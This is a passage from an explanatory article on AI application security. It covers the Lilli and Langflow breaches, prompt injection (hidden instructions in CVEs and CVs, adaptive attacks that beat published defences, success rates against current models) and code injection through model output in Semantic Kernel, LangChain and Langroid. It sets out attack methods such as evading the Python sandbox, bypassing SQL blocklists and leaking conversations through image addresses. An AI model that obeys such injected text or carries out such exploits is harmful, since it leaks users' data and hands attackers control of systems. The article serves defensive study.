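The two accounts are compatible. CodeWall said that it saw live data, including an employee identifier, but read only what it needed to confirm the flaws. It is also possible to count the messages in a database without retrieving any of them. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* includes criticism from the security analyst Edward Kiledjian, who thought that CodeWall had probably found a serious vulnerability but had overstated what it demonstrated and blurred the difference between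 having access to data and taking it. He also questioned whether McKinsey's policy on reporting flaws allowed anyone to read a live database.

The flaw had nothing to do with the model. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, described it as "Classic AppSec failures that just happened to reach an AI system". If McKinsey had built an ordinary document search tool with the same flaw, the same request would have given access to the database.

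The injection could have done more harm in a chatbot like Lilli than in a search tool, because chatbots store long discussions of clients and strategy rather than short queries. The risk to the system prompts was more serious. CodeWall said the injection also allowed the agent to write to the database, so one request could have changed the instructions that Lilli followed for every user. An attacker might have used this to skew financial advice, or to make Lilli put confidential details into text that consultants would later send to clients. CodeWall did not report changing any prompts.

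Changing how most ordinary programs behave means changing their code, which other programmers may review and which has a version history. Lilli's behaviour depended partly on text in a database table. Older software can have a similar weakness. If an online shop keeps its prices in a database, for example, an intruder could set every price to a dollar. Lilli's writable prompts greatly amplified this danger, because a skewed answer is harder to notice than a wrong price. CodeWall claimed that an altered prompt leaves no trace in the logs, but that depends on whether the database records changes to its tables.

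Least privilege would have limited the damage. The endpoint that saved searches needed only to add rows to one table. If its database account had allowed only that, the injection could not have reached the prompts or the chats.

Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) discusses Lilli alongside a simpler failure at Sears Home Services, an American repair company. The researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three of its databases open to the internet with no password. They held 3.7 million chatbot transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings, some of which kept running after customers thought the call had ended. A missing password would expose any database, but the company's chatbots and voice agents had filled these with home addresses, repair details and customers' voices. A call centre that recorded every call would have created a similar collection, so the decision to keep everything contributed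 more to the exposure than the model did.

### Langflow and other exposed AI services

No criminal attack on Lilli is known, but criminals have repeatedly attacked Langflow, a free program for building AI agents by dragging components together on a screen. In April 2025 the security company Horizon3.ai published details of a flaw that let anyone take over a Langflow server without logging in. Sunkavally (2025) explained in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that Langflow's endpoint for validating code passed anyone's input to Python's exec function, which runs whatever code it receives.

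The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, is a failure of complete mediation. According to Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025), most Langflow servers on the internet required a login, but this endpoint did not. The developers released a fix in late March. Scans for unfixed servers began two days after researchers published working attacks, and in May CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue. About 470 Langflow servers were then reachable from the internet, though it was unclear how many still had the flaw.

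The fix put a login in front of that one endpoint. In February 2026 another researcher, Aviral Srivastava, reported that a different endpoint led to the same exec call. This one had to work without a login because it served public workflows, but it also let visitors supply a replacement for the stored workflow, including new Python code. Srivastava's remedy was to stop accepting replacements. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) reported that attackers built working exploits from the written description alone. SC Media reported that the first attacks hit honeypots, decoy servers that the security company Sysdig had set up to attract them.

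Attackers have exploited at least six flaws in Langflow:

| Flaw | Mistake | Attacks confirmed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Ran visitors' code without a login | May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Let visitors replace a public workflow with their own code | March 2026 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Did not properly check where a request came from | May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | Let an uploaded file's name decide where on the server it went | Mid-2026 |
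| CVE-2026-55255 | Did not check who owned a workflow before running it | June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Ran visitors' code without a login on default installations | August 2026 |

Two of these come from alerts by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) and the later *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*. All six mistakes could also occur in software without AI, such as a drag-and-drop tool for automating invoices.

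The break-ins can do more damage because Langflow workflows often contain the keys an agent needs to reach its model, databases and cloud accounts. In the attacks of March 2026, intruders stole keys and credentials that gave them access to connected databases. An automation tool without a model would also store passwords, so how much language models amplify the damage depends on how many more systems people connect to agents than to other automation tools.

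The model contributed more directly to the ownership flaw, CVE-2026-55255. *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an attacker who ran other users' workflows and inserted the instruction "leak api keys". An ordinary workflow would have carried out its fixed steps, but one built around a model also accepts requests in plain language. The missing check was the same mistake as in the shop's refund function, and the model made it easier to exploit.

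Rapid adoption makes these flaws more dangerous. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* links the attacks to the popularity of Langflow, which more than 145,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub have marked as a favourite. A tool that needs no programming also lets employees set up servers without their security staff knowing, and Horizon3.ai warned that one such server is enough for a breach.

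Langflow's developers have struggled to keep up with vulnerability reports. When the security company Tenable reported CVE-2026-5027 in January 2026, they took six months to acknowledge and fix it, according to The Stack's *langflow instances are getting exploited again* (2026). Anderson's economic argument predicts such delays, since a young product gains more from new users than from careful repairs.

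Smaller projects attract attackers too. PraisonAI, a framework for running teams of agents, included an older server program with authentication switched off by default. Its developers disclosed the flaw on 11 May 2026, and The Hacker News' *PraisonAI CVE-2026-44338 Auth Bypass Targeted Within Hours of Disclosure* (2026) reported that a scanner was testing for it 3 hours and 44 minutes later. The scanner confirmed that it could get in but did not run any agents. LiteLLM passes requests from applications to different companies' models, and in September CISA added a flaw in it to the KEV catalogue, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

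None of these reports compares AI tools with other software that is equally new and popular, so they can't show that AI tools are worse. A comparison that assumes both were built with equal care also leaves out the effect of haste. If a company rushes out an assistant to keep up with competitors but would have taken more time over an ordinary product, the assistant is less secure in practice, even though the model caused none of its flaws.

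## Untrusted text that the model treats as instructions

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or the user. The attackers who broke into Langflow servers, by contrast, mostly exploited mistakes in ordinary code. Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the application, and indirect when the text sits in a document, email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. The name dates from 2022 and comes from SQL injection. Both attacks begin with unchecked input, but only SQL injection has a complete fix.

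### A query and a prompt

Suppose a recruitment site looks up job applicants by number. The unsafe version of its code joins the visitor's input to the query, and the safe version sends the two separately:

```
unsafe:  run("SELECT name FROM applicants WHERE id = " + input)
safe:    run("SELECT name FROM applicants WHERE id = ?", input)
```

The safe version is a parameterised query, in which the database engine treats whatever the visitor types only as a value to compare with the id. This holds for every input, so the developer doesn't need to recognise an attack to stop it.

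Now the site adds a model that scores CVs, an example that David C uses:

```
ask_model("Score from 1 to 10 how well this CV meets our requirements: " + cv)
```

A job applicant can add an instruction to approve the application, written in white letters on a white background. The recruiter can't see it, but the program that extracts the text from the file passes it to the model with everything else. The model may then score the application as instructed.

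The developer can't fix this with an equivalent of the question mark, because the model has no stage at which it settles the instructions before reading the data. It receives one sequence of tokens and calculates from all of them how likely each possible next token is:

P(next token | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Every token in the model's input can affect its output, whoever wrote it. Model vendors offer separate fields for the developer's instructions, the user's message and the contents of documents, but their software joins these fields into one sequence with markers between them. Training makes the model more likely to follow the text marked as the developer's, but this learned tendency can fail when the input is worded unusually. A database engine, by contrast, always treats the value that replaces a question mark in a parameterized query as data.

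The score has to depend on the CV, so the developer can't stop the attack by preventing the CV from influencing the model. The developer wants the model to treat the CV as evidence and never as instructions, but ordinary language has no grammar that separates the two. A CV can properly contain a request, such as asking the reader not to contact the applicant's current employer. Escaping, the early defence against SQL injection, could look for quotation marks, but an instruction injected into a CV needs no special characters. David C warns against filters that block known attack phrases because attackers can reword them endlessly.

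Ordinary checks still help, such as stripping out invisible text and accepting only a number from 1 to 10 as the model's answer. The second check limits an injection to changing the score, but an applicant can still use one to get a 10.

Applicants could cheat older CV-screening software by hiding keywords to get past a filter, so a language model that only scores CVs amplifies an old flaw at most. If the model can also send emails or open other applicants' files, an applicant can hide instructions in a CV to do those things. A keyword filter isn't vulnerable to that attack, so this part of the flaw is new.

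### Whether anyone can contain prompt injection

David C argues that developers should think of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead of a kind of code injection. An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, for example by making a shop's refund function check who owns the order. But he calls language models "inherently confusable" because they can't reliably tell whose request they are carrying out. Developers can make an attack less likely or less harmful, but some risk will remain, and he suggests that language models may not be suitable for systems that can't tolerate it.

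He also warns that prompt injection could cause a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection if companies don't design for it as they add generative AI to most of their applications. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and it took about a decade of break-ins to produce better tools and habits. The comparison may be too hopeful, because the wave of SQL injection subsided after web frameworks built in a complete fix, and no such fix exists for prompt injection.

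Eleven months earlier, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft's AI red team were more optimistic. They expected prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, which engineers have "largely mitigated" but never eliminated. A buffer overflow is a memory error, to which C and C++ programs are prone, in which a program writes more data into a space than fits there.

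The two sides agree about the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues told developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output and may reveal any private information in its input. They cited theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it.

They are optimistic about making attacks more expensive. Since a determined attacker with enough resources can break any system, the practical aim of security is to make an attack cost more than it earns. Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models before release, and other developers can do the same. Regulation can also require better security practices and punish attackers.

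The history of buffer overflows partly supports this view. Compilers and operating systems made the flaw much harder to exploit, even in programs whose developers never found it. But some of these protections work by separating data from instructions, which language models can't do. An operating system can mark a region of memory as data, and the processor won't run its contents as code. David C gives the example of a feature of Arm processors that tags memory according to its purpose, but nobody has built an equivalent for the tokens in a prompt.

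The protections against buffer overflows are also incomplete. Out-of-bounds writes, a broader weakness that includes many buffer overflows, still rank third among weaknesses in MITRE's analysis of exploited flaws. So prompt injection could remain a major cause of breaches even if Microsoft's forecast proves correct.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

If Microsoft's forecast is right, defences should make attacks take noticeably more effort. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested whether published defences do this. They objected that developers usually test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against automated attacks not adapted to it. A real attacker would study the defence and change tactics.

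The researchers attacked 12 defences. Their method was a loop: write some candidate attacks, try them on the defended system, keep the most promising ones and use them to write better ones. They ran the loop in four ways:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording bring its output closer to the attacker's goal.
- A reinforcement learning attack trains a second language model to write attacks and rewards it when they work.
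- A search attack has a language model vary the best attacks so far, generation after generation.
- In a public competition, more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack most likely to succeed. Two defences mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model, and attacks on both succeeded at least 96% of the time. The other ten address prompt injection, and the table shows results for eight of them.

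| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Over 90% |
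| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%. The attacks on the other two defenses, StruQ and Data Sentinel, worked in every case the researchers tried.

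The successful attacks show why the defences failed. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the attackers presented their task as a step the system required before it could do the user's. Models trained to resist injections followed text that imitated the developer's instructions. Many of the texts that got past the detectors resembled routine office policy, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate documents. MELON runs the model a second time and asks it only to summarise a file. Attackers beat it by instructing the model to ignore the injected text if that was its task, so the second run showed no sign of the attack.

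On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in the competition collectively succeeded in every scenario.

The attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed a large computing budget, and their search attack on the detectors received the detector's confidence score after each try. Someone who emails malicious instructions to a stranger's assistant usually learns nothing from a failed attempt. The percentages therefore measure what a determined attacker with time and feedback can do, not how often attacks succeed in practice. But they do show that a defence's score against old attacks is a poor measure of how hard it is to break.

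Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a newer defence from the University of Waterloo and two other universities that trains an agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Stock attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against two small models trained this way. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks worked on them when the model was unprotected. PIPETTE did much better than the defences in the table, although the tests and models differ, and attackers with more tries might succeed more often.

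### Success rates on current models

The makers of the largest models also train them against automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker the company built because its newest models had become too good for the usual robustness tests. GPT-Red learned by attacking a group of defender models, which learned to resist it while still completing their tasks. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that in a trial on a real vending machine run by an AI agent, GPT-Red cut the price of one item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

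GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of new scenarios against GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This large improvement partly reflects how well the model learned to resist one attacker.

Indirect injection remains harder to stop than direct injection. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Sol 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. Indirect injections are probably harder to reject because they arrive inside material that the user has asked the model to use.

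Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports several tests of indirect injection. The security company Gray Swan ran one of them, using 1,804 attacks that people had written in public competitions and that had worked on several models. The attacks covered 37 scenarios, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against the earlier Claude Opus 5, and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. The rate for most other models was between 24% and 53%.

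Anthropic also reports a harder test, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models. The attacker then had 200 tries at each scenario against the newer models. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 9.26% of its tries and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on probes, which inspect tool results for hidden instructions before the model acts on them, the success rate fell to 2.05%. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios.

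Fable 5.1 was more robust than Opus 5 against the competition attacks but less robust in the coding test, where the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust than both. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact scenario they will attack, and that repeated tries make detection more likely.

Combining a model with other safeguards has produced the best results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran with a scanner for incoming text and a filter that blocks dangerous actions. Without these, the success rate was 3.7%. The true rate with the safeguards could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about 5% of the time, since 0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05.

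*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, tests newer models on longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon 2.4% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 7.6%, Claude Fable 5.2 10.0%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 50.0% and Grok 4.5 91.4%. They succeeded 33.3% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. PromptArmor built the attacks from methods its researchers had found in real products. It has a commercial interest in high success rates, just as model makers have an interest in low ones.

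Even so, models differed widely in all these tests, and the best ones resist attacks far better than those of a year or two earlier. This supports Microsoft's view that developers can make attacks harder. Some attacks still got through in nearly every test, as expected from David C's argument.

### What repeated tries add

A low success rate protects an application only if attackers can't try very often. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

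Pₙ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because the attacker fails overall only if every try fails. With p at 1%, ten tries give the attacker a 9.6% chance, 100 tries about 63% and 300 tries about 95%. Reducing p to 0.1% means that the attacker needs about 1,000 tries to reach the same 63%.

To check this formula, the table compares several published results with what independent tries would produce. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of Gray Swan's attacks on an earlier Claude model after one, ten and 100 tries. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen.

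| Model and test | One try | Repeated tries, measured | Repeated tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, competition attacks | 0.07% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, competition attacks | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

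The 0.07% for Fable 5.1 comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, which Anthropic rounds to 0.1%. The formula works well for a few attempts but overstates the danger when there are many.

The main reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent does 100 kinds of task. Attacks never work on 90 of them and work 10% of the time on the other ten, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who makes 100 tries at one task, chosen at random, succeeds only if it is one of the vulnerable ten. The chance of success is about 10%, compared with 63% if every task had a 1% success rate. The coding test on Fable 5.1 shows the same pattern. If the 9.26% success rate had applied equally to every scenario, 200 tries at each would almost certainly have broken all 40, but nine were never broken.

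Attempts are also not independent if they are versions of the same attack. The Waterloo researchers compared two automated attack tools and retrained a small model separately on the successful attacks from each. The model trained on 7,132 attacks from one tool was easier to hijack than the model trained on 4,282 from the other. At worst, new attacks succeeded against it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers' explanation is that the tools kept rewording a few tricks. If a model resists a trick, rewordings of it will probably fail too.

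Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts, because p rises from one try to the next. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single messages and 24.7% of the time in conversations where the attacker could rephrase and escalate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. Three of Amazon's models were more vulnerable to single messages than to conversations. The study's categories include hate speech and specialised advice, so it seems closer to a test of jailbreaking than of instructions hidden in documents.

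An attacker can also send the same attack to many people. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions that goes to a thousand inboxes, each with an assistant that summarises the mail. Suppose the email has a 1% chance of working on any one assistant. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker can expect about ten victims and will almost certainly get at least one. If all the assistants use the same model and react in the same way, there is a 99% chance that nobody is affected and a 1% chance that all thousand are. The expected number of victims is ten in both cases, but the risk is much harder to notice in advance when the assistants all react alike, because a company could see no successful attacks for months and then have every assistant compromised at once.

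Whether low success rates deter attackers depends on what each try costs them. If a successful attack earns g and each try costs c, attacking pays as long as

p × g > c

An attacker who gains $5,000 from a successful attack and succeeds 1% of the time can spend up to $50 per attempt without losing money on average. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% lowers this limit to $5, which is still far more than an email costs to send. Better models alone would therefore have to make the success rate extremely low before such attacks became unprofitable. Defenders can also raise the attacker's cost per attempt, c, or lower the gain, g. David C advises logging failed tool calls, which can raise c by exposing attackers while they are still refining an injection. Limiting what the model's output can do lowers g.

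## Model output passed unchecked to code, databases and browsers

An injected instruction does little damage if the application only displays the model's output as plain text. In many applications, though, the model writes a search term, a calculation or a database query, and the application passes that text to an interpreter. Most programmers have learned to distrust what a visitor types into a form, but developers often don't check the model's output because it arrives in an ordinary variable and seems to come from their own program. Every token the model reads can affect what it writes, so anyone who can influence the prompt can influence what the interpreter executes.

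### How a city name became code

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's free framework for building agents, a library of ready-made parts that connect models to tools. In May 2026 Microsoft described a flaw that its own researchers had found there, CVE-2026-26030. To demonstrate it, they built a small agent that finds hotels. It works as follows:

1. A user writes "Find hotels in Paris."
2. The model outputs a call to a tool named search_hotels, with the city set to "Paris".
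3. The framework writes a filter that will discard hotels in other cities. It pastes the city into a line of Python text: `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`. A lambda is a small function without a name, and this one takes a hotel record x and returns true if its city is Paris.
4. Python's eval function turns this text into a working function, which the framework applies to the hotels.
5. The framework ranks the remaining hotels by how similar they are to the request.

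The mistake is in the third step. The quotation marks around Paris show where the name begins and ends, but a name may contain a quotation mark. Even an ordinary search for hotels in L'Aquila would break this filter, because Python would read the apostrophe as the end of the name, and the rest would cause a syntax error. An attacker can choose the rest so that it is valid Python, and eval then runs it.

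To get such a "city" into the tool call, the attacker needs a prompt injection that makes the model search for it. In Microsoft's demonstration, a single prompt opened the calculator on the machine running the agent. Researchers often use the calculator as harmless proof that an attacker could have started any other program.

Someone who built a hotel agent this way would never have typed eval, because the framework's default filter called it. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10. The actual danger was probably smaller, because the flaw affected only agents that used the Python version of the framework with a search tool backed by its in-memory store, which the same record advises against using in production. CISA knew of no attacks the day after publication in February.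 Microsoft disclosed the flaw alongside CVE-2026-25592, in which the framework mistakenly let the model write files to the host machine.

### Why the blocklist failed

Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated that someone might smuggle code into a filter. Before running one, the framework broke the text down into its grammatical parts and applied three protections:

- The filter had to be a single lambda, which ruled out longer programs and import statements.
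- It could not contain any name on a list of dangerous ones, such as eval, exec and open.
- It ran in an environment without Python's built-in functions.

Microsoft's researchers got past all three protections. Requiring a lambda didn't stop them, because a lambda can contain malicious code. Their attack used several names that were missing from the list and didn't need the built-in functions. In Python, every value is linked to its type and the types are linked to one another, so an expression can start from an ordinary value and follow these links to the part of Python that loads new modules. From there it can run operating system commands. The researchers also found that the check missed forbidden names written in an alternative notation, though their attack didn't rely on this.

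The list of dangerous names was a blocklist, which forbids what it lists and allows everything else. It works only if its author anticipates every dangerous operation in the language and every way of writing it. An allowlist follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults by permitting only what it lists, so a forgotten entry blocks a legitimate search instead of letting an attack through.

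Microsoft's fix has four layers, three of them allowlists:

- The filter may contain only certain kinds of expression, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values.
- It may call only functions on a list of safe ones.
- The only name it may use on its own is that of the record it is checking, x, so it can't refer to Python's operating system module, for example.
- It may not use certain attributes, the names that follow a dot, if they lead into Python's system of types.

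The fourth layer is still a blocklist. Attributes are hard to put on an allowlist because ordinary filters use them too, as in x.city, and each application's records have different fields. This layer seems to have been added last. According to NewReleases, a site that republishes release notes, version 1.39.2 had already "inversed the filter logic" of the in-memory store, which probably refers to the move to allowlists. *CVE-2026-26030*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, found that the later patch added the blocked attributes. Since every version before 1.39.4 counts as vulnerable, the allowlists alone were apparently not enough.

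All four layers inspect code that the framework didn't have to generate. A simplified comparison shows the alternative:

```
unsafe:  eval("lambda x: x.city == '" + city + "'")
safe:    lambda x: x.city == city
```

In the safe version, the function's behaviour is fixed before it receives the city, as with a parameterised database query. The city can then contain any characters and will only ever be compared with other cities. A later copy of Semantic Kernel's code, hosted by Morph, still builds the filter as text but first converts the city into a properly written Python value. This should also allow searches for names with apostrophes, such as L'Aquila.

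### Calculations in LangChain and Langroid

Frameworks had been making this mistake for three years. LangChain, one of the first popular frameworks for LLM applications, included a "math chain" for answering questions that involved arithmetic, which language models of the time did badly. The model translated the question into Python, and the framework ran the result. *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, states that prompt injection could make the chain run any code through Python's exec function. The vulnerability had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

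By that July the chain was using numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions, instead of exec. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that numexpr's evaluate function called eval internally without properly sanitizing its input, so LangChain had the same problem again, this time through a third-party library. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the repaired version.

Langroid, another framework, had a similar problem in 2025. One of its agents answers questions about a collection of documents, and the model can specify a calculation to run on them. Langroid passed that calculation to the eval function of pandas, a data analysis library, so an attacker who influenced the model could take over the machine. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), the fix cleans the input "to tackle the most common attack vectors" and adds warnings to the documentation, which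 suggests that less common attacks might still work.

Attackers could bypass the fix in a closely related agent that answers questions about tables. Averlon's *CVE-2025-46724* describes the original flaw in that agent, which Langroid fixed in the same release and in the same way. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) reported the bypass in February 2026. Langroid had put a number of table operations on an allowlist, but one of its checks returned "false" for invalid input when it should have raised an error, and nothing kept expressions away from Python's internal attributes. An attacker could chain permitted operations together to reach eval. An allowlist therefore has to be safe for every combination of operations it permits, and the program has to stop when a check fails.

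### Queries that the model writes

The hotel agent can keep the city separate from the code because the model only supplies a value. A database assistant can't do this because it turns questions such as "Which customers ordered twice in March?" into SQL, so the model has to write the whole query.

Langroid's SQLChatAgent is such an assistant, and NVD's *CVE-2026-25879 Detail* (2026) explains how it could give an attacker control of the database server. With the right permissions, PostgreSQL can run programs on its server, MySQL can read and write files, and Microsoft's SQL Server can open a command shell. If the agent's database account had such permissions, an attacker who influenced the model could use them. The attacker didn't have to talk to the agent, because it also read the data that its queries returned. For example, a customer could leave instructions in a delivery note, which the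 agent could read when an employee asked about deliveries.

Langroid's developers responded in version 0.63.0 by allowing only SELECT statements, which are meant for reading data, and adding a blocklist of dangerous patterns. Two more flaws became public on 9 July 2026:

- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50180* (2026) points out that a SELECT statement can also call functions. The blocklist had missed a family of PostgreSQL functions for inspecting the server's files, so an attacker could read any file on the server with what looked like an ordinary query. Version 0.64.0 fixed this.
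- NVD's *CVE-2026-54760 Detail* reports that the extended blocklist recognised a function only if an opening bracket came straight after its name. PostgreSQL accepts the same call in other spellings, which the filter let through. Version 0.65.1 fixed this.

The blocklist failed both times because it searched the query for suspicious strings, and PostgreSQL allows the same operation to be written in many ways. The database's own permissions are more reliable because the engine applies them after it has determined what the query does. By default, PostgreSQL lets only administrators read arbitrary server files with these functions. An agent whose account could read only the orders table could still have revealed every order, but it could not have reached the files, however the attacker wrote the call.

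Such an assistant is hard to repair without making it less useful. Ma and colleagues asked 20 combinations of coding agent and model to patch vulnerabilities of three types, in which software executes a query from the model, lets it act through tools, or displays its output unsafely. Sixteen of the 20 fixed nothing in at least one of these types. On average, about 72% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. A patch strict enough to block the attack can also block legitimate questions, while a looser one that keeps the assistant useful leaves it open to attack.

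The groups were small, with only four display flaws, so the complete failures are weaker evidence than they may seem. A combination that could fix 30% of display flaws would still fix none of the four about 24% of the time, since 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. Newer models may also do better than those tested, which included GPT-5.2-Codex.

### Replies shown in a browser

The shop's support page no longer neutralises special characters, because the assistant's replies may contain links and formatting. If the page inserts each reply unchanged, a script in a reply will run in the customer's browser while they are logged in, a flaw known as cross-site scripting.

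Applications usually protect browsers from unsafe model output with an allowlist of harmless markup, but images that are harmless in an ordinary page can be dangerous in a chatbot's reply. Browsers fetch images automatically, and an image's address can contain any text. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that tell the model to add an image from the attacker's server and include part of the conversation in its address. When the reply is displayed, the browser sends that text to the attacker without the user clicking on anything.

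An image in a product review would also make the customer's browser contact the reviewer's server, but the reviewer has to write the image's address in advance, without seeing the customer's conversation. The model has the conversation in its input and can copy it into the address, so this leak is new. The shop can prevent it by allowing images only from its own server.

Model output can also cause trouble in the code that parses it, before it reaches a tool or a screen. Ma and colleagues cite CVE-2025-9141, a flaw in the tool-call parser of vLLM, a program for running language models.

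### What the language model adds

Pasting input into eval is an old mistake. As with the homework helper, the hotel search would be just as vulnerable with a web form in place of the model. It might even be easier to attack, since a visitor can type code straight into the form, whereas a model may refuse to pass it on or may alter it. If the agent reads only what its visitors type, the amplification ratio is therefore about 1 or lower. Microsoft ran its demonstration on a local model and gave no success rate, so it isn't clear how often the strongest models would pass the code on.

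The ratio rises when the agent also reads what other people have written. Imagine that the hotel search is an internal tool at a travel company with 50 employees. To attack the form, someone has to be an employee or break into an employee's account. To attack an assistant that also reads hotels' websites, it is enough to have a hotel website. With invented numbers, suppose the chance of an attack within a year is 0.1% for the form and 2% for the assistant, and that a successful attack costs $500,000 either way:

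L₀ = 0.001 × $500,000 = $500

L₁ = 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000

The ratio of 20 comes entirely from reach, because the attacker's code runs on the same machine with the same rights in both versions.

Microsoft (2026) described how a single web page opened by a browsing agent could let an attacker run code on the computer hosting the agent. The flaw was in a development version of AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents, and arose because the agent could both browse untrusted pages and contact privileged services on its own computer. Microsoft fixed it before the affected part reached PyPI, where most people get Python packages.

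Language models also make existing input checks less useful. A form can offer a menu of cities or reject anything that isn't a letter, space or apostrophe, and many websites have a firewall that looks for code in incoming requests. Neither works well for an assistant that accepts free text, because the dangerous text may not exist until the model writes it. In the demonstration of Langroid's first SQL flaw in *PYSEC-2026-382* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, the incoming message contained no readable SQL, so a filter searching it for SQL would have found nothing. A firewall on incoming requests also doesn't inspect the web pages that the agent fetches.

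The program therefore has to check the model's output just before passing it to the interpreter. This is simple for the hotel agent, since the program can reject any city that isn't in its list of hotels. It is much harder for the database assistant, because almost any query could be a legitimate way to answer someone's question.

Microsoft advises treating every tool argument that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. It compares today's agents to early web applications, which passed visitors' input directly to databases and file systems. Developers may make this mistake more easily with agents, because tool arguments come from a model they chose and instructed, while form input obviously comes from strangers.

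### Whether these are just code injection bugs

Someone could object that these failures aren't really about language models. Passing untrusted text to an interpreter is a mistake security engineers have warned about for decades, and a programmer who never makes it is safe with or without a model.

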